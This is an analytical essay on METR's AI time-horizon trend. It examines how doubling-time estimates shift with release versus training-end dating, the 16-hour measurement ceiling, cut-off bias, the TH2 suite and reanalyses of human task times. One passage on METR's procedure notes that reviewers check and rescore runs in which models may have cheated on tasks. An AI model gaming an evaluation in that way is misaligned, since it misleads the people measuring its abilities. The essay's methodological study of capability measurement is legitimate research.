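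Epoch AI's measures also may not confirm each other, even where they agree. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, points out that researchers design benchmarks partly in response to what current models can do. The speedups in the Capabilities Index and in METR's horizons could therefore both result from how people measure AI. WeirdML shows no speedup, so the pattern isn't universal, but its short history makes it a weak counterexample.

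### Crossing the range from 2 to 30 minutes

In an October 2026 study, Nguyen and Fithian found one possible measurement problem of this kind, which is that METR's tasks hardly get more difficult for AI between 2 and 30 minutes in length. Instead of assuming, like METR, that difficulty rises steadily with task length, they fitted a flexible curve shared by 26 AI models. This curve predicted results on unseen tasks better than their baseline on all 12 scores they used.

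Part of the 2024 speedup may have come from models crossing the flat range, where a small gain in ability could produce a large gain in horizon. On METR's original tasks, the best horizon was in that range from GPT-4 in March 2023 until the second Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached the upper end in October 2024. This connection is an inference that Nguyen and Fithian don't make, and they write that they don't challenge the exponential growth.

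A flat stretch of tasks could have made growth in mid-2024 look unusually steep, but the timing only partly supports this explanation. Horizons did grow quickly in the second half of the period when models were crossing that stretch, doubling about every 96 days from GPT-4o to the second Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But in the first half, from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, they grew by less than one doubling in 14 months, although the tasks were just as flat. Growth also stayed fast after the models had left the stretch, with horizons doubling about every 121 days from the second Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, and the flat tasks can't explain that later growth.

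Another of the study's results counts more directly against the idea. Nguyen and Fithian scored each model's ability without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these scores almost exactly match METR's published horizons, with an R² of 0.996. METR's method draws a straight line through the flat range and relies on results from the whole suite, so its horizons seem to track ability quite well even in that range. If so, the speedup in METR's chart is mostly a speedup in ability. Correcting the horizons for the flat range would make the climb through that range look even steeper.

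The flat range is a bigger problem for the comparison between old and new models. The new method changes the horizons of six GPT-4-era models the most. Their horizons are 2 to 15 minutes, and some move outside METR's original 95% intervals. In a series that starts in 2023, models from that era determine the slower of the two rates. If one of them had a horizon of 4 minutes rather than 8, the ratio between the rates would change considerably, even if the newer models were measured exactly.

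## Dating models by release or by the end of training

An error in a model's date can distort the trend as much as an error in its horizon. On the long-run trend line, where horizons double every 207 days, moving a model by four months shifts it as far from the line as changing its horizon by a factor of 1.5. On the line from GPT-4o to o3, where horizons double every 114 days, the same move is equivalent to a factor of about two. METR puts the usual uncertainty in a single horizon at about a factor of two in either direction, so at the recent pace, four months of uncertainty about a model's date matters just as much.

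### METR's rule and its exceptions

Kwa and colleagues plot each model at its release date, which they define as the day the developer "first publicly announced" it. This definition makes no difference for most models on the chart, which were announced and released together, but it matters for GPT-2, the model with the most leverage on the long-run slope.

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019, but released only a small version that day and held back the full model until November 5. The copy of METR's data on *AI Doubling Rate* uses the February date. Using the November date instead would shorten the doubling time for the twelve record-setting models up to o3 from 207.5 days to 193, a slightly larger change than leaving GPT-2 out, which gives 196. The February date is better for a chart of research progress, since the full model already existed, while the November date is better for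 a chart of what the public could use.

Kwa and colleagues at METR made an exception for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 because OpenAI no longer offered the original versions. They tested davinci-002 in place of GPT-3 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct in place of GPT-3.5. OpenAI advertised these substitutes as performing as well as the originals. METR plotted the results at the original models' dates, May 28, 2020 and March 15, 2022.

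This is a sensible exception. OpenAI released both stand-ins in 2023, after GPT-4, so neither would have set a record if dated by its own release. The fit would then lose two of its three oldest points, and the doubling time would be 213 days. But the exception relies on OpenAI's assurance that the old and new versions are equally capable. If the original GPT-3 had half the horizon of its stand-in, the doubling time should be 199 days. The same error for GPT-3.5 would make the doubling time 204 days.

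The trend fit does not use the date on which METR posts a result. According to METR, a measurement usually takes at least one to two weeks, and there can be a long gap between starting one and publishing it. METR posted o3's horizon on the day OpenAI released the model, but it added DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, in June 2025. Dating models by when METR posted their results would therefore shift DeepSeek-V3 six months later than its release and leave o3 unchanged.

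### A robustness check without a number

Kwa and colleagues tried dating models by training as one of their robustness checks, listed as "Estimated training date vs estimates of release date". They describe their results as "largely robust" to the changes on the list. Neither their paper nor METR's January 2026 release gives a doubling time for this check. The checks also used a slightly different version of the analysis, with somewhat different human times and a different filter for task success.

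"Largely robust" is believable for the long-run trend, because a few months' difference in lag changes little over six years. It is less believable for the recent trend, which covers a much shorter period. METR publishes its data and analysis code, so anyone with a list of training completion dates could redo the fit, but that list is hard to get.

### When the lag changes the slope

Let s be a model's training completion date and r its release date, both in days. Suppose the release lag changes steadily over time:

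lag = L + c × s

Here L is the lag at the start of the series, and c is the number of days the lag grows for each day of training date. A negative c means the lag is shrinking. The release date is the training date plus the lag:

r = L + (1 + c) × s

Putting this into the trend line fitted to release dates, log2(horizon) = a + b × r, gives

log2(horizon) = (a + b × L) + b × (1 + c) × s

The slope by training date is therefore b × (1 + c), and the doubling times are related by

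doubling time by training completion = doubling time by release / (1 + c)

If c is zero, the lag is constant and the two doubling times are equal.

Suppose the lag between the end of training and release falls from eight months to two over 24 months of training dates. Then c is −6/24, or −0.25, and a doubling time of 4 months by release date becomes 5.3 months by training completion date. Counting doublings gives the same answer. Because the lag shrinks by six months, the release dates span 18 months. At 4 months per doubling, that is 4.5 doublings, and 24 months divided by 4.5 is 5.3 months.

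A growing lag between the end of training and release makes progress look slower when models are dated by release. If the lag rises from two months to eight over a series of releases spanning 30 months, the training completions span only 24 months. With 7.5 doublings of the horizon over that series, the doubling time is 4 months by release date and 3.2 months by the end of training.

The length of the series matters as much as the size of the change. Over six years, the same fall from eight months to two makes c only −0.08 and changes a doubling time of 7 months to 7.6. The choice of date could therefore matter a good deal for the claim of a recent speedup while hardly affecting the long-run rate.

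Lags that shrink over time could create the appearance of a speedup, but lags can also vary from model to model without any trend. If progress follows training dates, this variation adds noise to the release dates, which tends to make a line fitted to them too flat and could hide part of a speedup. If the lags have a standard deviation of about two months, the effect on the twelve-model fit is less than 1%. The effect is large for the seven models from GPT-4o to o3, where a doubling time of 114 days by release date could correspond to roughly 82 days by the end of training.

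### GPT-4's seven months

GPT-4 reportedly finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI released it about seven months later, on March 14, 2023. Among models near the start of the recent trend, GPT-4 has the best-known lag and the most influence on the fit. Its leverage is 0.46 in the fit to the thirteen models since 2023 on METR's original tasks.

| Extra lag for GPT-4, compared with all other models | Doubling time since 2023 (days) |
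|---|---|
| None | 165 |
| 4 months | 181 |
| 7 months | 195 |

The last row overstates the correction because it assumes that the other models came out as soon as their training ended. The middle row is more realistic, and would fit if the others were typically released about three months after training. In either case, GPT-4's date accounts for a good part of the difference between the doubling time since 2023 and the long-run one. In the fit that starts with GPT-2, moving GPT-4's date by the full seven months changes the doubling time only from 207.5 days to 210.5, because that date is close to the average for the models in the fit.

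It isn't obvious that August 2022 is the right date, however. OpenAI wrote in its release announcement, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that it had spent six months "iteratively aligning" GPT-4, which accounts for most of the time between August and the release in March. Developers first train a model on a very large body of text (*pre-training*) and then adjust it to follow instructions, refuse some requests and, in newer models, reason at length (*post-training*). Alignment work changes the model, and METR tested the March version. If post-training counts as part of training, GPT-4's lag was probably closer to one month than seven, and most of the correction in the table disappears.

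The end of pre-training is an even worse date to use for reasoning models, because much of their skill at long tasks probably comes from the reinforcement learning done afterward. Using it would credit a developer with abilities its model didn't yet have. The end of post-training matches the measured score, but it is harder to find out.

### Two models called o3

OpenAI announced o3 on December 20, 2024, 117 days before releasing it. The same day, Willison (2024) quoted its score of 75.7% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles meant to test reasoning on unfamiliar problems. METR dates o3 to its release in April 2025, although METR's rule about the first public announcement, read literally, seems to require the December date.

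On METR's original tasks, the doubling time from o3 to Claude Opus 4.5 is 137 days counting from o3's release and 209 days counting from its announcement. With the horizons re-measured in January 2026, the doubling times are 158 and 242 days, respectively.

Changing one model's date affects a regression less when the series is long. The table shows the doubling time for four sets of record-setting models, using the original horizons. If o3 is dated to December, Claude 3.7 Sonnet no longer sets a record, so the right-hand column omits it.

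| Models in the fit | o3 in April 2025 (days) | o3 in December 2024 (days) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to o3 | 207.5 | 207 |
| GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 165 | 165 |
| GPT-4o to o3 | 114 | 86 |
| o3 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 164 | 260 |

Neither of the longer fits moves, but the two shorter ones shift a long way in opposite directions.

The December date is wrong for METR's measurement, though, because the two systems were different models. OpenAI confirmed this to ARC Prize, the non-profit behind ARC-AGI, which had tested the earlier system. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), the December version handled only text, while the April version also accepted images. OpenAI had tuned the April version for chat and other products, and offered users less computing power per answer than the December tests had used.

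The scores also differed a lot. The December system got 76% at its lower computing setting and 88% at its higher one. The released o3 got 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium, and at high it failed to answer most of the puzzles. Part of the gap comes from the December system's extra computing power, and part may come from its training data. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* notes that OpenAI had trained the December system on the benchmark's public training set. OpenAI said it had not directly trained the released model on that set. On METR's software tasks, the December system might have done worse than the released o3, which had four more months of development, or better if given enough computing power.

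METR's date is consistent with its rule if April was when OpenAI first announced the model that METR tested. It is unknown when that model finished training, but it could have been between December and April. That would put the doubling time to Claude Opus 4.5 between 137 and 209 days, assuming Claude Opus 4.5 is still dated by its release.

Dating o3 by the end of training and Claude Opus 4.5 by release mixes two kinds of date. Claude Opus 4.5 also finished training before its release, so a fair comparison has to move both dates earlier. If both models had a lag of 117 days between the end of training and release, the doubling time would be 137 days again. If o3's lag was 117 days and Claude Opus 4.5's was two months, it would be 172 days. With the same lag for o3, it would be 209 days only if Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on the day its training ended.

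### Claude Mythos Preview, a partial release

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes it as the company's most capable model to date. Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations, not to the public, through a program for securing important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the partners.

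Anthropic held Claude Mythos back because the model could find and exploit software flaws, and the company wanted to give the software industry time to prepare. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, as Willison (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

There are at least three candidate dates for such a model:

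- **February 24, 2026:** Anthropic made a first early version available to its own staff, after a review of the model's alignment.
- **April 7, 2026:** Anthropic announced the model and gave it to its partners.
- **June 9, 2026:** Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra safeguards, to the general public. *Behold Mythos!* reports that its less restricted counterpart, Claude Mythos 5, went at first only to selected partners.

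These dates are 92, 134 and 197 days after the release of Claude Opus 4.5. The doubling time from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Mythos Preview is more than twice as long with the last date as with the first, whatever horizon METR measures for Claude Mythos Preview.

Under METR's announcement rule, Claude Mythos Preview dates to April 7. But METR's web page describes the measurements as covering public frontier models, and METR's stated policy is to publish a horizon once a model is public. METR added Mythos Preview on May 8, when most people still couldn't use it. It also labels the entry "early". If METR tested a version close to the one Anthropic's staff had in February, the model may have had the measured abilities several weeks before April 7.

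A partial release also complicates the record rule, because a later public model has to beat the restricted one to count as a record, even if it is by far the best model most people can use. A chart of what developers can build should include the restricted model, but a chart of public access would need to leave it out and keep the later one.

A single release date describes models like Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Mythos 5.1 less well than it describes GPT-4, which had one public launch. In October 2026, Anthropic expanded its program for giving security professionals broader access to its models. The program had three tiers of access, and Claude Mythos 5.1 was among the models it covered.

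### Have lags become shorter since 2023?

Developers rarely disclose when training ended, so the evidence comes from a handful of intervals that don't all measure the same thing.

| Model | From | To | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of most pre-training data, September 2021 | Release, March 2023 | 18 months |
| GPT-4 | Reported end of training, August 2022 | Release, March 2023 | 7 months |
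| GPT-4o | End of pre-training data, October 2023 | Release, May 2024 | 7 months |
| o3 | Announcement of a different version, December 2024 | Release, April 2025 | 4 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | First internal use, February 2026 | Restricted release, April 2026 | 6 weeks |

The third row relies on OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card*, which gives October 2023 as the cutoff for the pre-training data. OpenAI can't have finished training the model before collecting its data, so GPT-4o's lag was at most about seven months. The real lag was probably much shorter, since the same method gives an upper limit of 18 months for GPT-4, whose reported lag was seven months.

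Only the first and third rows are directly comparable, and the interval fell from 18 months in the first to seven in the third. The lag could have shortened, but it could equally be that OpenAI spent less time preparing the data or training the model. The interval in the last row is short partly because it ends at the restricted release. The time from the first internal use of Claude Mythos Preview to the public release of Claude Fable 5 was about three and a half months.

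These intervals make it plausible that lags shrank after GPT-4, but they don't establish by how much. They can still be used to test whether a shrinking lag explains the speedup, because the lag would need to have shrunk by a certain amount to account for it.

#### The speedup from GPT-4o to o3

The seven record-setting models from GPT-4o to o3 came out over 338 days, and the time horizon doubled every 114 days when measured by release date. For the doubling time measured by the end of training to equal the long-run 207 days, the training end dates would have to span about 614 days. The lag between the end of training and release would then have to be about 276 days, or nine months, shorter for o3 than for GPT-4o.

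Shrinking lags could have exaggerated the fast growth of 2024 and early 2025, but they can't account for all of it if GPT-4o's lag was at most seven months or so. Even in the most extreme case, in which OpenAI finished training GPT-4o as soon as it had the data and released o3 on the day its training ended, the doubling time would be only about 190 days. If the lag fell by a more realistic three months, the doubling time would be about 145 days.

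#### The trend since 2023

The case is less clear for the trend that starts with GPT-4. The next table uses a lag of seven months for GPT-4 and several possible lags for Claude Opus 4.5, because Anthropic has not disclosed a comparable lag for that model. It assumes that lags changed steadily between the two models.

| Lag of Claude Opus 4.5 | Doubling time since 2023, original tasks (days) | Doubling time since 2023, January 2026 tasks (days) |
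|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 150 | 119 |
| 7 months (no change) | 165 | 131 |
| 4 months | 181 | 143 |
| 2 months | 191 | 151 |
| None | 201 | 159 |

METR's January fits for all years gave a doubling time of about 196 days with either set of tasks. On the original tasks, if the lag between the end of training and release fell from seven months to two, dating models by the end of training would lengthen the doubling time since 2023 to almost that figure. On the newer tasks, the same fall would close only about a third of the gap, and even a fall to zero would leave the doubling time since 2023 more than a month shorter than 196 days.

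So on the original measurements, dating models by release might alone have produced most of the apparent speedup since 2023. The January 2026 measurements are harder to explain that way. Both columns also depend on counting GPT-4's six months of alignment work as part of the lag between the end of training and release. If those months count as training instead, the lag was already short in 2023 and could not have shrunk much since.

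Claude Mythos Preview suggests that the lag between the end of training and public release could now grow again. Anthropic delayed general access because the model was unusually capable, and other developers may do the same as their models become more dangerous. If lags grew with capability, the doubling time would be longer when measured by public release than by the end of training. A trend fitted to public releases could then show a slowdown even if research continued at the same pace.

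### Choosing a date for the question

Release dates are practical because anyone can check them. They also suit questions about what people can use, such as when AI might take over a certain kind of office work or when a criminal could get help with an attack. A model that only its developer can run does not directly affect either of these, even if its time horizon is long.

Training completion dates suit questions about research, such as whether reinforcement learning sped up progress or how quickly a developer turns more computing power into longer time horizons. Release dates add noise to these questions because finished models can spend months in safety tests or waiting for a product launch. But if an analyst has to guess most of the training dates, the guesses may add more error than the release lag did. Subtracting a fixed period, such as three months, from every release date doesn't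 help, because it gives every model the same lag.

The date a developer's staff begin using a model may matter more than its release date or the end of its training for predicting how soon AI will speed up AI research, because a model can start doing that work before the public hears of it. Anthropic's disclosure of the February date for Claude Mythos Preview is therefore useful, and similar dates from several developers would allow a third version of the trend, based on internal use.

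Until developers publish more end-of-training dates, release dates are the better default for fitting the trend line. The formula for a changing lag can show how much a given result depends on that choice. A trend fitted to release dates predicts when a model with a certain time horizon will become available, so a forecast of when its developer will have it should use an earlier date. Judging by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-4, the difference could be anywhere from six weeks to seven months.

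## Models too capable to measure, and the fits of late 2026

A model needs both a date and a time horizon to be included in the trend, and in 2026 METR could no longer get usable time horizons for the strongest models. The newest model in its TH1.1 series came out in April 2026. Developers kept releasing stronger models after that, so a fit to the series in autumn 2026 covered progress only up to the spring.

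### How models go missing

METR publishes a model's time horizon once the model is public and METR has an estimate it is confident in. It doesn't promise to measure every model, because its capacity is limited. It prioritizes measurements that help assess the risks of AI acting autonomously, and it sometimes measures other models to answer a research question or out of curiosity.

To measure a model, METR first tries it on a small practice set to find agent software that suits it. METR then runs the model six times on each task in the main set, about a thousand runs in all. The runs could finish in a day, but METR often has to restart them because the infrastructure or the tasks break. Reviewers then check any runs in which the model may have cheated, and rescore some of them. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its page 15 days after Anthropic released it.

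METR's log of additions ends on May 8, 2026, with Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 still listed as unmeasured. No earlier gap between additions had lasted much more than ten weeks. By October, *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026), a study of whether coding agents will lead companies to build software instead of buying it, described the series as no longer actively updated.

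Limited capacity can keep a model off the chart whether it would fall above or below the trend line. Requiring a defensible estimate is more troublesome, because whether METR can defend an estimate depends partly on how high it is. METR can use its task suite to estimate the horizon of a model that fails most of the long tasks, but not of one that solves most of them, so the models left out for this reason are the ones with the longest horizons.

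### The 16-hour limit

The last addition, on May 8, was an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR also posted a notice that day that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The model's estimate was just over that limit. Malo and colleagues report that the highest horizon in METR's data is 17.4 hours, for a model released in April 2026.

The limit comes from the shortage of long tasks in a suite that was already nearly saturated. If a model solved every task, the logistic curve would have no finite horizon. Most of the human completion times for the long tasks are also estimates.

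The published figures for Mythos Preview show how little evidence separates one very long horizon from another. Its 80% horizon was 3.1 hours. In its March note, METR gives the relation between the two horizons as

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

With h at 17.4 hours, this makes β about 0.8. The fitted curve then predicts success on 65% of attempts at eight-hour tasks. If the true horizon were twice as long, with the same β, the prediction would be 76%. On 20 eight-hour tasks, the model would be expected to solve about 15 instead of 13. Two unusually easy tasks, or two with wrong human times, could therefore double or halve the estimate.

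This problem affects the 80% horizon less, because Mythos Preview's 3.1 hours is well inside the range the suite covers. In the two months between Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, in the spring of 2026, the 80% horizon grew by a factor of 2.7, from 70 minutes to 3.1 hours, while the 50% horizon grew by a factor of 1.45, from 12.0 to 17.4 hours. Reliable performance had lagged for a year, but it may have been catching up just as the better-known 50% horizon became unusable.

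The limit also left no way to settle some forecasts. Ajeya Cotra's January forecast was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40, as she recalls on Planned Obsolescence. Nearly all of that range is above 16 hours, so TH1.1 could show that her forecast was too low only by producing an estimate in the range that METR had already called unreliable.

### What a cut-off does to the slope

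Malo and colleagues exclude models with a 50% horizon above 16 hours from their fit, saying this follows METR's fitting rule. The reason for the rule is sound, but selecting models by their measured score can bias the slope.

Suppose true horizons double every four months, and two companies each release a model in month 16 with a true horizon of 16 hours. Measurement error makes one estimate too low and the other too high by the same factor.

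| Model | Date (month) | True horizon (hours) | Measured horizon (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| D | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| E | 16 | 16 | 11.3 |
| F | 16 | 16 | 22.6 |

With all six models, the errors in E and F cancel and the fit gives the correct doubling time of 4.0 months. The 16-hour rule removes F and keeps E, which raises the doubling time to 4.4 months. In a fit that starts with C, it rises to 5.3 months. Without measurement error, E and F would both be on the line, and dropping either would not change the doubling time. The bias arises because the rule keeps a model measured too low and discards an equally good one measured too high.

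Ignoring the limit can also distort the trend. If a model G with a true horizon of 32 hours were added in month 20, the suite might measure its horizon as anything from 16 to 64 hours. G would have high leverage because it is the newest model, so the slope would depend largely on the least reliable measurement in the series. Depending on G's error, the doubling time could be between 3.6 and 4.5 months for all seven models, and between 3.2 and 5.5 months for the five from C onward.

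An analyst can avoid both problems by choosing a cut-off date instead of a cut-off score. Ending the example before month 16 drops E and F together and gives 4.0 months again. Another option is *censored regression*, which treats a model above the limit as having a horizon of at least 16 hours, without relying on the exact estimate. This keeps the information that the model was very capable, which the cut-off rule discards.

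The rule has distorted the actual TH1.1 trend only slightly so far, because it removes only Mythos Preview. The line that Malo and colleagues fitted to models since 2023, which has a doubling time of 129 days, gives a horizon of roughly 10 hours at that model's release date. Its measured horizon is 17.4 hours, about 1.7 times as long. In a rough calculation with the 13 record-setting models from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, adding Mythos Preview shortens the doubling time from 129 days to about 125. The result would be about 130 days if the model's true horizon were half the estimate, and about 120 days if it were twice the estimate.

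The bias from excluding models above 16 hours would have grown if METR had kept adding models to the same suite. After Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February, a new record-setting model could enter the fit only if it scored between 12 and 16 hours. That gap is 0.4 doublings, or less than two months of progress at the recent rate. The fitted line crosses 16 hours around the end of June 2026. After that, a frontier model on the trend would be excluded, and only models that had fallen behind it or that METR had measured too low could be included, so the fit would eventually have shown a slowdown however fast models were really improving.

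As stated, Malo and colleagues' rule also removes Mythos Preview from their fit of 80% horizons, where its score is probably much better measured. A separate limit for each success rate would make more sense.

### The October 2026 fit

Malo and colleagues fitted two lines to METR's frontier models, one starting in 2019 and one in 2023. The line from 2023 gives a doubling time of 129 days (95% interval 102 to 154 days), which agrees with the figure others took from METR's file that autumn.

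To see how much their projections depend on the list of models, they resampled the models 10,000 times, refitted the line each time, and reported the middle 90% of the resulting dates. They note that this range reflects variation among the selected models but not uncertainty about METR's tasks.

| Success rate and task length | Trend since 2023 | Trend since 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, one working week (40 hours) | December 2026 | November 2027 |
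| 50%, one working month (167 hours) | September 2027 | November 2028 |
| 80%, one working month | September 2028 | August 2030 |
| 80%, one working year (2,000 hours) | January 2030 | August 2032 |

Resampling the models since 2023 gives dates from April 2027 to February 2028 for a 50% horizon of one month. The line that starts in 2019 reaches that horizon in November 2028, nine months after the end of that range. The choice of starting year therefore matters more than which models happen to be in the list, and resampling a list that begins in 2023 can't show the effect of that choice.

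About half of the 14-month gap between the two lines comes from their slopes. The rest arises because the slower line already runs well below the newest measurements. That line, which uses the all-years doubling time of about 188 days, is at 3.7 hours when Claude Opus 4.6 came out, less than a third of the 12 hours that METR measured. If both projections started from those 12 hours, the faster would reach one working month in June 2027 and the slower in January 2028, seven months apart. That comparison depends on one uncertain measurement, but the slower line's dates are hard to accept as forecasts when the line is so far below current measurements.

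#### Checking an old trend against new models

Malo and colleagues also fitted a line only to frontier models released before late February 2025, when Anthropic previewed its coding agent Claude Code. All eight models that came afterward had longer horizons than the line predicted, and the median horizon was 3.6 times the prediction. That gap is 1.85 doublings, or roughly a year of progress at the long-run rate.

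This test is fairer than most because the dividing date comes from a product launch, not from a bend someone noticed in the horizons. A forecaster who trusted the earlier trend would have been badly wrong. But the eight models are not independent evidence of faster growth, because each new record is higher than the last by definition. After one large jump above the old line, later records will usually stay above it even if growth has returned to its former rate.

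A lasting speedup, unlike a single jump, would keep widening the gap between new models and the earlier trend. METR's figures show the gap widening. From o3's 121 minutes in April 2025 to Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026, the horizon doubled about every 115 days, which put the newer model roughly one doubling further above a 188-day trend line than o3 had been. However, the Claude Opus 4.6 measurement, which most favors a lasting speedup, is also one of the least precise. Its 95% interval starts at 5.3 hours, and at that value the doubling time since o3 would be 212 days, which is what a single jump followed by the old rate would produce.

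Malo and colleagues looked for newer evidence in other benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index included 12 models released in September 2026, among them GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but its points don't convert into hours of human work. On Vibe Code Bench, in which models build web applications from short descriptions, the nine recent models they selected scored between 86% and 92%. That benchmark may soon have the same problem as TH1.1, with little room left to tell the best models apart.

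### Longer tasks and a new doubling time

METR responded with a new suite, TH2. Kinniment and colleagues presented the results on November 20, 2026, under a title that calls model capabilities "harder to measure". Their evidence comes from public models, so the trend excludes stronger systems that developers have not released.

The suite includes more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. Longer tasks address the 16-hour problem because they are hard enough for a strong model to fail, so the point where its successes end can be measured instead of extrapolated. But the lengths of these tasks are estimates, and the newest models' horizons depend on them most. If the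 estimates for long tasks are too high relative to those for short ones, growth will look too fast.

The doubling time reported with the update is 3.6 months, or about 110 days, which is tenfold growth a year. This could be mistaken for a speedup or a slowdown if it is compared with an estimate that has a different starting year. It is shorter than the 129 days for TH1.1 models since 2023 but longer than the 89 days that METR gave in January for models since 2024.

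Even the comparison with 129 days would be weak evidence that progress sped up during 2026. In January, the change of task suite shortened the doubling time since 2023 by 35 days, with no newer models added. The fall from 129 to 110 days is only about half as large, and this time both the tasks and the list of models changed. A clean test would first fit the trend to the TH2 horizons of only those models that also have a TH1.1 horizon, to show the effect of the new tasks. Adding the later releases would then show the effect of the new models.

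The oldest models are an obstacle to such a test because the original GPT-4, which strongly influences the slope, is no longer available. A TH2 trend going back to March 2023 would have to reuse GPT-4's old horizon or estimate a new one from tasks that the two suites share. If the trend combined a 2023 horizon from one suite with 2026 horizons from another, any difference between the two scales could distort the slope.

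#### Work that is hard to score

Some of the new work is hard to place on a time horizon chart. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, a task relevant to automating AI research, and its staff judged the results. The staff considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports, but they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

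The grades suggest progress, but they can't be used to calculate a doubling time because the difference between one staff judgment and the next has no obvious size. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

Epoch AI's caution about hard-to-check work also applies to the time horizon. OpenAI reported the same week that its models did worse on real tasks assigned by its employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original suite. A suite made mostly of checkable tasks could keep showing a steep trend even if models were improving more slowly at other work. Choosing different models would not correct this bias, because developers train all the leading models on checkable work.

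### A reanalysis of the human times

Nine days after METR's update, ErnestScribbler published the reanalysis in which the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. It varied the human task times and left the list of models and their dates unchanged. METR treats the average time of the people who finished a task as exact. The reanalysis allowed for people who had tried and failed, averages based on only a few attempts, and tasks that no one had completed, whose times METR had estimated.

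Allowing for this uncertainty widened the confidence intervals of the horizons by 14%. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. An increase is plausible, because averaging only the successful attempts leaves out people who would have needed longer.

The increases affect the slope only if they differ between models. A 28% increase is 0.36 doublings and a 47% increase is 0.56. Even if the oldest model had the smallest increase and the newest the largest, the difference would be 0.2 doublings, compared with the seven and a half between GPT-4's 4 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours. The doubling time would change by about 3%.

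The effect does more harm if the limit stays fixed at 16 hours. Raising Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 28% to 47% puts it between 15.4 and 17.6 hours, so the cut-off could remove it from the fit. Removing it would lengthen the doubling time since 2023 from 129 days to about 135, by the same rough calculation as for Mythos Preview. METR's rough correction for overestimated task lengths could instead add a model, since a 30% reduction would lower Mythos Preview's horizon to about 12 hours and bring it into the fit. An analyst who changes the human times should therefore move the limit as well, because the 16-hour limit on what the suite can measure is based on METR's original times.

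ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger professionals, who would finish them faster than the people who did the easier tasks would have. The recorded lengths of the hard tasks would then be too short, and so would the horizons of the newest models. If the correct times for the longest tasks were twice the recorded times, the trend from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6 would gain one doubling and the doubling time would fall by about 12%, from 129 days to 114. The public data can't test this because they don't show which people attempted which tasks, so ErnestScribbler has asked METR for that information.
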